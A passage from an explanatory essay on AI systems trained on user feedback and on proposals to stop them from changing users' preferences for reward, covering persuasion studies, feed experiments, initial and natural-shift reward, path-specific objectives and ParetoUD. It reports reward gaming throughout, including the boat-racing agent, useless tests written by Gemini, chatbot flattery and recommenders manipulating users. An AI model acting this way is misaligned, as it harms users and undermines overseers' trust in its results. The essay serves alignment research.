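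Shah defended approval mainly by arguing that people's mistakes with it are less dangerous than their mistakes with rewards. In a well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Rewarding points had seemed reasonable to the designers, but a person watching would not have approved of each turn in the circle. Someone who rewards an agent for collecting berries may also unintentionally reward it for seizing power to get more of them. Someone who approves individual actions can object the first time the agent tries this.

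Ngo replied that a person who notices the bad behaviour could also penalise it through the reward. He and Shah broadly agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences will be. If they cannot, approval has the same weaknesses as those estimates. Shah thought that overseers could use other standards, and that with help from AI they might remain more capable than the systems they supervised.

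The later experiments support Shah's argument in some conditions and Ngo's in others. Shah's argument holds when an early step already looks strange or undesirable to someone the system has not yet influenced. The useless tests that Gemini wrote under ordinary training are an example, and MONA prevented them. Ngo's argument about semi-myopia holds when the system has already influenced the rater, or when approval depends on an outcome that the system can game, as in the loan task. Neither kind of rating protects people much if every step is pleasant and they also like the result.

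How long a developer should wait therefore depends on whether the consequences become clear before the assistant changes what the user values. A television's resolution is clear on delivery, probably before a shopping chatbot has had much chance to change what the customer values. Alice can say the next morning whether the lentil soup kept her full. The effects of her diet on her health may take months to appear, and in that time an assistant that talks to her every day could change how much she cares about those effects.

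## Do deployed systems change what people want in a lasting way?

A chatbot may change someone's mind only briefly. Even a lasting change may not come from training on ratings, because companies can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and people also form opinions from accurate and useful answers. To show that the incentive created by user feedback matters in real products, researchers would need evidence that a system changes what people want, that the change lasts, and that training on this feedback made the system cause it. They now have good evidence of persuasion and some evidence that it lasts, but little evidence about the role of training.

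### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest effects come from chatbots that researchers instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. In the first two, AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points out of 100 compared with a chat about a non-political topic, while elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3.

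The AI seems to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell which claims were accurate, and their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. An immediate rating would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

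In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. If users rated such conversations, they might reward the persuasion, though the researchers did not train a model on such ratings.

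It is less clear that the AI changed what people wanted. Someone who has just read 37 claims about a policy may want the same things as before but now believe the policy will deliver them. A change in donations is closer to a change in preferences, but the AI gave people facts about what their money would achieve, so beliefs may explain that result too. Measuring only attitudes or only behaviour is also risky, because Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that the effects of AI persuasion on the two were uncorrelated.

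### What remains after a month or more

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants. Among 2,782 people from the policy experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and this time neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

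In some studies, more of the effect remained after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that David Rand of Cornell University, who worked on experiments with voters in several countries, said about a third remained after a month in the United States. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) found that a chatbot reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and a disguised follow-up survey still found an effect a month later.

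A system that people use every day could have a lasting influence even if its effect fades, because it can renew the effect. Suppose a conversation each month adds 10 points to someone's agreement with a policy, and a third of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. The effect would settle at 15 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. But repeated arguments may lose their force or annoy people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

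### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated influence during everyday use, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
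- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when economic policy came up, and most people probably don't discuss that with a chatbot very often. Velez and colleagues argue that because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations, survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is a useful correction to the idea that a chatbot can easily change anyone's mind about anything, given enough time.

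The experiment is weaker evidence about influence that a system learns from ratings, because the researchers chose the topic and had the chatbot argue against the user. A chatbot trained on ratings could learn to influence people on the subjects they raise most often, in the direction they find most pleasant. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users mostly learned to agree with people. The experiment's comparison group also used a chatbot, so it could not measure any influence that ordinary chatbots have.

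Others have noticed the same gap between experiments and daily life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. One obstacle for a campaign is getting people to talk to its chatbot. A popular assistant doesn't have that problem, so the lack of visible results from campaigns is only weak evidence about assistants.

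### Feeds over weeks and months

Social media feeds can influence people without anyone starting a conversation about politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

Among people who had used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable with the algorithm, compared with 20 per cent without it. The researchers found no effect on party allegiance or feelings about the two parties. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on political views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the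 2020 US election also found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no effect on attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues think that first exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects, which would explain why switching it off changes so little. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. If so, earlier studies that only switched algorithms off could have missed a real influence. But following different accounts can keep affecting what people see without any lasting change in what they want. The people who started on the chronological feed, which is not X's default, were also a minority of 24 per cent and may respond differently from everyone else.

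Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched to X's algorithm, but the experiment did not test whether the change in their opinions made them engage more. It therefore does not show that the algorithm changed opinions because doing so raised engagement, which was the incentive in the simulated recommender systems. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional media, which could have changed opinions whatever the reason for the ranking.

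*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a longer experiment in which Stray, Baker and colleagues tried to improve people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 participants either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, such as a feed that favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts or one with added news from credible sources.

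Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. They could alter feeds only on desktop computers, which may have diluted the effects. The change lasted until the final survey, but the altered feeds were still running then, so we don't know whether it would have continued without them.

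People with the alternative feeds spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, making partisan users more polarised always increased their clicks, but on X, a change that reduced hostility coincided with more use. Whether a system trained on engagement is rewarded for polarising its users therefore seems to depend on the platform.

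### Flattery and everyday use

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary chatbot conversations change people's opinions at all. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side clearly moved people towards it, while ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate for ordinary conversations was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations shifted opinions even when the model was not told to persuade. The researchers measured these shifts straight after the conversation. The shifts did not seem to come from the model simply agreeing with the user.

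Flattery is common enough in real use to matter if it has lasting effects. Anthropic found that Claude was too ready to agree with users in 9 per cent of conversations where they asked for personal advice, and 25 per cent of those about relationships, according to Glavcom's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, a Ukrainian summary of *New York Times* reporting. Personalisation may add a little to this. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, describes a test in which 167 users put the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with memory on and off. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance.

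Agreement from a chatbot may do little to harden political views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot told to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days. A chatbot told to strengthen their views had no such effect in the other direction. This is some reason to doubt that flattery gradually makes people more extreme. But people who volunteer an opinion on immigration have usually held it for a while, so the finding may not apply to someone who is still undecided, as a person asking whether their partner is manipulating them may be.

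A flattering chatbot might also change how much people rely on other people. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, according to *Un experimento sin ChatGPT*, an article on the Argentine news site iProfesional. Those who stopped for 14 days felt slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Their general well-being did not change. About a fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group. The study did not test whether flattery was responsible or whether people's preferences had changed.

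### Tying a change to the training

A convincing test would give people versions of the same system that differ only in the feedback used to train them. It would also include a group that does not use the system, and it would measure what people want without relying on how they use or rate the system.

The group without the system matters even when the two versions clearly differ. Suppose researchers ask people to rate how much they want to eat healthily on a 100-point scale, before and after six months with an eating assistant. The figures below are invented.

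| Change with immediate ratings | Change with other feedback | Change with no assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5 | People changed for other reasons |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | Both versions put people off healthy eating |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | Training on immediate ratings made the assistant put people off |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | The other feedback made the assistant encourage people |

The two versions differ by 5 points in each of the last two rows. We can tell which version changed people only by comparing each with the group that had no assistant.

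Even the result in the third row could be a side effect that did not increase the assistant's reward. The researchers could check this by having everyone rate the same set of replies at the start and the end. If people who had used the version trained on immediate ratings rated its typical replies higher at the end, the change in their preferences would also have raised its reward. Repeating the test with different training horizons would show whether the assistant had been optimizing for later ratings or had only pleased people at the time.

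Preferences are best measured by researchers outside the company, some months after people have stopped using the assistant. They could pair a survey with a real choice, such as a voucher for one of several meals. They could also tell people the facts about their diet before asking again, to separate changed preferences from false beliefs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like to change, for instance how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and afterwards whether they approve of the change.

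None of the experiments described so far combines these features. The feed experiments measured attitudes with surveys and had comparison groups, but they varied what people saw rather than the feedback used in training. Liang and colleagues gave real people two versions of a shopping chatbot trained on different feedback, but told them what to want and observed them for only about five minutes. Williams and colleagues controlled the training, but their users were simulated. Companies regularly compare differently trained versions on real users, but the published accounts mostly describe ratings and continued use, both of which could improve because the users had changed.

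The evidence that real systems respond to such incentives is weaker. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that social media companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, as one would expect if their systems had learned that such posts bring engagement. But people also share angry posts with each other, and publishers produce more of what spreads, so the systems may not be the main reason such posts are common. The example also concerns immediate reactions more than lasting changes in what people want.

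A proper test of small effects needs many participants. A simple comparison needs about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.12, the size of the one on X, would take about 1,100 people per group. Detecting the 0.034 effect of covert argument would take about 13,600 per group, or more than 40,000 for three groups, though adjusting for people's earlier answers could reduce this considerably.

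A large platform could find that many users in a day, since Meta tested its video survey on more than 10 million. Outside researchers usually cannot retrain the systems or even inspect them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to help, because a clear demonstration of manipulation would damage the company that allowed the study. A company could run the test itself, but it would have to decide whether it is acceptable to give people a version it suspects will change them for the worse.

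## What can be added so that changing the user does not pay?

A developer can decide to train a system differently without proof that it changes its users. Several proposals keep a long horizon, so that a tutor or an eating assistant can still plan ahead, but try to stop the system from gaining reward by making the user easier to please. Most of them target the second of the two links behind that gain, the one from the changed user to the reward.

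### Rating by the user's original preferences

One option is to let the user, as they were at the start, judge everything that follows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this objective initial reward. In the notation used earlier, the system maximises

U_IR = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where θ₀ is the user's cognitive state before the system has done anything. A developer comes close to this by fitting a reward model to someone's ratings, freezing it, and training the system against it over long simulated conversations. The system can't raise its score by making the user a more generous rater, because the user's later ratings no longer count.

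For Bob, this works if he gives his ratings in his natural state. Ten steps of conspiracy theories then earn −1,000, and ten steps of inaction earn 100. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fitted the model, the best policy shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest by chance, the system will convert him again, because conspiracy theories still score higher under the frozen ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

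Lock-in can also prevent changes that most people would welcome. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Refitting the reward model every few months may not help, since a person the system has kept in one state may well ask to stay in it.

Freezing the ratings doesn't even ensure that the system leaves the user's preferences alone. Derek, the would-be poet, has never acted on his ambition, but his AI assistant could persuade him to. A life of poetry is best by his original preferences, so the best policy pushes him into it and keeps him there. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and rates each step at −10, but those ratings don't count. Every optimal policy changes Derek, so there is an influence incentive, and it moves him away from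 the preferences that the developer froze. Carroll and colleagues point out that the best policy stays the same however unhappy he later becomes.

Derek's preferences change as a side effect, but changing a user's preferences can also be how an assistant gets a higher score. In another example from the same paper, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, so the reward under his original preferences rises from −1 to 0. The anxious Charlie rates the same situation at −5. Preferences affect what people do as well as how they rate it, and a frozen reward model blocks only the effect on ratings.

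### Rating by the preferences the user would have had

To avoid lock-in, the developer can let the judge change over time, but only in the ways the user would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues call this natural-shift reward. At each step t, it weights the ratings of every possible version of the user by the probability that the user would have been that version at that time if the system had done nothing:

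Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Suppose a boy who loves prank videos would have tired of them by sixteen. From then on, the system earns reward for what he would like if he had tired of them, so it gains nothing by keeping him interested in them.

Derek is no better off, because without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who doesn't write but still wants to be a poet. The objective can also overvalue clickbait. In the earlier example, a trusting user gives 5 points for news and 8 for clickbait, while a disillusioned one gives 2 and 0. If the default feed shows news, the user would have stayed trusting, so the trusting user's ratings apply throughout. Ten pieces of clickbait then score 80 and ten pieces of news score 50, but the real user gives 8 points for the first piece of clickbait and nothing for the other nine.

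The drawback is different in Diana's case. Without the AI trainer she stays tired, so her tired self judges the trainer's nudges, and the trainer never gives any. Relying on the unassisted self's judgment rules out any improvement that a user would not have made alone, unless that self happens to approve of the steps towards it.

### Scoring actions as if the user had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, go further and take the user's change out of the whole calculation. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The designer decides which parts are delicate and which are not, and the system then scores an action a by

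the expected return from a, with the delicate parts as they would have been after a default action ā

All the other effects of the action still count. In the diagram of this calculation, no arrow runs from the action to the user's preferences, so the system has no control incentive over them.

This would deal with Charlie's case if the designer treated his target as delicate. In the calculation, he still aims for two units and therefore still drinks one, so the assistant gains nothing by making him anxious. Under natural-shift reward, which replaces only the preferences used to judge the outcome, the assistant would still frighten him.

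An agent trained this way doesn't try to keep the delicate part from changing. In a small test, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long route. When it was made to act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short route. Likewise, a recommender trained this way could adapt to changes in a user's interests that it had not planned.

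All of this requires an estimate of a user who doesn't exist. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to get one:

- simulate how the user's preferences would develop under a default policy that the designer trusts, such as random recommendations
- use a rule for how such preferences usually drift
- assume that they stay as they are

They prefer the simulation where the designer can build a good one. A frozen model of a user's preferences is an example of the last option. Decoupled approval, in which the overseer rates an action other than the one the system carried out, is a variant of the simulated default. With any of these methods, the incentive to change the user returns if the estimate depends, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation. Experiments on users can't fully settle whether the estimate is right, because beyond a single step the objective involves a user who has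 lived through the consequences of a recommendation without being changed by it, and nobody can observe such a person. The designer therefore has to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions.

The researchers tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may try to win readers by serving them well. When the simulation's outer loop compared recommenders, it used estimated interests instead of the real ones. Across 100 runs, all three kinds of estimate slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the simulated default slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

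The drift slowed but did not stop. Users on this site became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeated the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since these beliefs already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user for whom the most interesting posts happen to be the most radicalising, so a recommender could radicalise that user simply by looking for interesting posts.

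The designer's choice of which parts of the world to treat as delicate matters as much as the mathematics. If a reader's trust is treated as delicate, the system ignores the disillusionment that clickbait causes and shows more clickbait. If trust is treated as an ordinary part of the world, the system accounts for this disillusionment but also has an incentive to cultivate trust it may not deserve.

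### Penalising shifts outside a safe range

A developer can also count users' real reactions but penalise the system for changing the users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues choose some preference shifts they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise departures from them. Their two crude examples are preferences that stay as they were at the start and preferences that drift as they would have with random recommendations. Ideally they would have used the preferences of someone who could see all the content and choose freely among it, but no such user exists to collect data from.

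To estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences, the researchers trained a neural network on records of the lists users had seen and the items they had picked. The records didn't include preferences, so the network estimated them from each user's history, then used an assumed rule for how people choose to predict the next choice. Training fitted these predictions to the real choices. To preview a new recommender, the researchers took a list from it, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added that choice to the history, and repeated the process.

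They then measured how far a shift was from a safe one by asking who would have liked the chosen items:

distance = Σ_t E[engagement under the user's actual preferences − engagement under the safe preferences]

The distance is large if the items please the user only because the user has changed. Subtracting two such distances from engagement amounts to adding up three scores for the same items, from the user as they are now (real-time reward), as they were at the start (initial reward), and as they would have been with random recommendations (natural-shift reward). The researchers gave the three equal weight.

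The table gives the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement by actual preferences | By original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
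| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, the longer horizon raised the total instead of lowering it, but the long-horizon system got about 30 per cent less engagement than it had without the penalty. The higher total is partly to be expected, since the penalised systems were trained on it. The result shows that a system can stay near the safe shifts and still hold people's interest, but not that the people would be better off.

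A real company couldn't train this way, because it never observes its users' preferences and wouldn't want to try an untested system on them. So the researchers repeated the long-horizon training, using the neural network to simulate the users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total when evaluated on the true preferences, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36.

The network was less reliable for evaluating systems. It estimated that the first unpenalised long-horizon system would score 1.28 by users' original preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and 2.05 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher, but it overrated the system that had changed users' preferences the most, so a developer who relied on it to approve a release could approve a harmful system.

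Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will leave out good ones. A tutor who gets a student to enjoy algebra would be penalized unless the list included that shift. The starting point is also a problem, because a platform that introduced the penalty today would measure shifts from preferences that its earlier versions may have produced.

### Accepting only what every version of the user would endorse

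A stricter rule replaces the penalty with a ban. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider allowing only policies under which the user's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, and choosing the one with the highest real-time reward. This stops Derek's assistant from making him miserable, but in most of their examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

They propose another rule that permits influence when nobody could object to it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the user that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

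EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total when version θ judges every step. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. The combined rule, ParetoUD, avoids comparing ratings between versions because each version judges policies only on its own scale.

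The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. So the assistant may encourage either career but must not leave Taylor stuck.

With Bob, the rule collapses. Suppose a policy shows him k conspiracy theories in H steps. Natural Bob gives it

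10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k

and gives inaction 10H, so he objects to even one. The influenced Bob would gain 200 points from each, but he can't outvote his other self. Inaction is all that remains, which is surely right for Bob. Diana's ratings are identical, so her trainer can never nudge her either. Carroll and colleagues accept that this may make the rule impractical, and add that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its developers might ask whether to build it at all.

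*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that the rule is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. Taylor's case shows that this is too strong. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but the demand for efficiency rules it out when every version of the user prefers something else. A more serious problem is that the versions will rarely all agree. The rule gives a veto to every version the system could create, including a conspiracy theorist whom Bob has never been and hopes never to become. The system would have to withhold a documentary Bob would enjoy if that other self would hate it.

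In Charlie's case, ParetoUD lets the assistant persuade him to aim for three units of water, because every version of him would rather see him drink two than one. The anxious version is anxious in both outcomes, so his anxiety cancels out of the comparison. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether becoming anxious was worth it.

### Asking people how they want to change

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Diana might say on a good day that she wants to become someone who exercises and is happy to be nudged toward it, while Bob might say that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. With these statements, we can distinguish two cases that look identical from their ratings of actions alone. Alice also expressed a meta-preference when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

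Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting users rate such changes directly. Kanwal and Tran instead use meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They also set out several limits, two of which they define as follows.

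Inner coherence caps how much conflict the system may cause between the layers. If D_coh measures how strongly they disagree about what to do, a policy is allowed only if

Σ_t γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

where ε_coh is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. An assistant that kept tempting Alice with burgers while she still cared about her health would use up that allowance. Reflective endorsement caps how much the person, looking back from their final state, would regret the way things went.

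Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and don't test it. Both limits allow the most concerning cases. Once Bob is a committed conspiracy theorist, he approves in retrospect, just as he does under final reward. He may also be less conflicted than before, since a system that wins someone over completely leaves no layers in conflict. Kanwal and Tran also call for bounds on manipulation, and preventing these cases would depend mostly on those bounds.

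Recording people's wishes in advance avoids that problem, as long as the system hasn't already influenced them. But people may not have many such wishes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others distrusted the biases of the system's builders. A general objection like this would help Bob, but an assistant can't use it to decide what to do for someone who has asked it to push them.

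People's answers may also vary for no deep reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports a study in which laypeople made hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney, several times over a number of days. Some of their preferences shifted, and their choices alone could not show why. *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends also asking people for their reasons. An assistant that heard Alice say "I've read about the diet and it isn't for me" would have better grounds for dropping her old instruction than one that heard only "order the burger".

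An advance instruction also brings back a form of lock-in, this time at the user's request. Alice can't change her mind if the instruction is permanent, but it won't help her on Thursday evening if she can cancel it at any moment. A developer could make cancellations take effect after a day, which would help when she is hungry but not when an assistant has been influencing her for a month.

### A button that costs something to press

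People often spend time on things they don't much value, and a system that learns from time spent will show them more of those things. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how patient users must be to steer such a system towards what they value. The analysis concerns how far ahead the user looks, rather than how far ahead the system does.

Each user in the model has a deliberate side, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side, which decides for how long. Everyone spends longer on tempting items, but some users get more out of a less tempting kind, like someone who puts on calm music to work but can't resist a favourite singer. To maximise engagement, the system shows each user whatever it predicts will hold them longest, given what it has inferred about them.

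A user who wants calm music can refuse the tempting songs, but gets nothing while refusing. Let r_b be the value of a calm song, r_a the value of a tempting one, and γ the discount the user applies to later songs. In the hard case, where other people's tastes push the system towards tempting songs, the user can refuse one and get calm songs from then on, or give in throughout. Refusing is better if

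γr_b / (1 − γ) > r_a / (1 − γ)

which means that γ must exceed r_a / r_b. Expressed as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), the user has to look ahead more than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

steps. Shirali calls this the critical horizon. If a calm song is worth 10 and a tempting one 8, it is 5 steps. If the tempting one is worth 9, it is 10 steps, because there is less to gain from holding out. Users with shorter horizons give in, and the system ends up training them instead.

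Now add a small button that signals disapproval and costs the user c to press, perhaps in time or attention. The user can press it and still enjoy some of the tempting songs, because the system no longer needs a flat refusal to work out who it is dealing with. The critical horizon becomes

(r_b − q·r_a + c) / (r_b − r_a)

where q is the time the user spends on a calm item divided by the time spent on a tempting one. With values of 10 and 8, a tempting song that holds the user twice as long, and a cost of 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If the button cost 4, the benefit would disappear.

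Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the system knows how each type of user behaves, and that a user's interests stay fixed during a session. The result therefore applies to systems that misread users' preferences, not to systems that change them. Still, it suggests that a "not interested" button can correct a system that treats attention as approval, and that the button should be easy to press.

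The button also works only because these users engage with tempting items less often. A system that optimizes only for engagement gains nothing by responding to complaints from someone who always engages anyway. If it could change what users enjoy, it could make them unwilling to turn items down, and the complaints would stop too.

### What each proposal requires

The table covers the proposals as their authors describe them. Clicks and other reactions to single items count as per-action ratings.

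| Proposal | Per-action ratings | Outcome-level ratings | What neither kind of rating provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Yes, from before the system has any influence | No | A reason to trust the user's starting point |
| Natural-shift reward | Yes | No | An estimate of how the user would have changed without the system |
| Path-specific objectives | Yes, in the news-site test | No | The same estimate, plus a decision about what is delicate |
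| Penalty on shifts | Yes | No | A model of how preferences change, plus a list of safe shifts |
| ParetoUD | Yes, from every version of the user | No | The judgements of people the user may never become |
| Limits based on meta-preferences | Possibly, to estimate well-being | Yes, for reflective endorsement | The user's wishes about their own future preferences, and agreed limits on influence |
| Costly signal | Yes, as a button on each item | No | A user who is still willing to turn things down |
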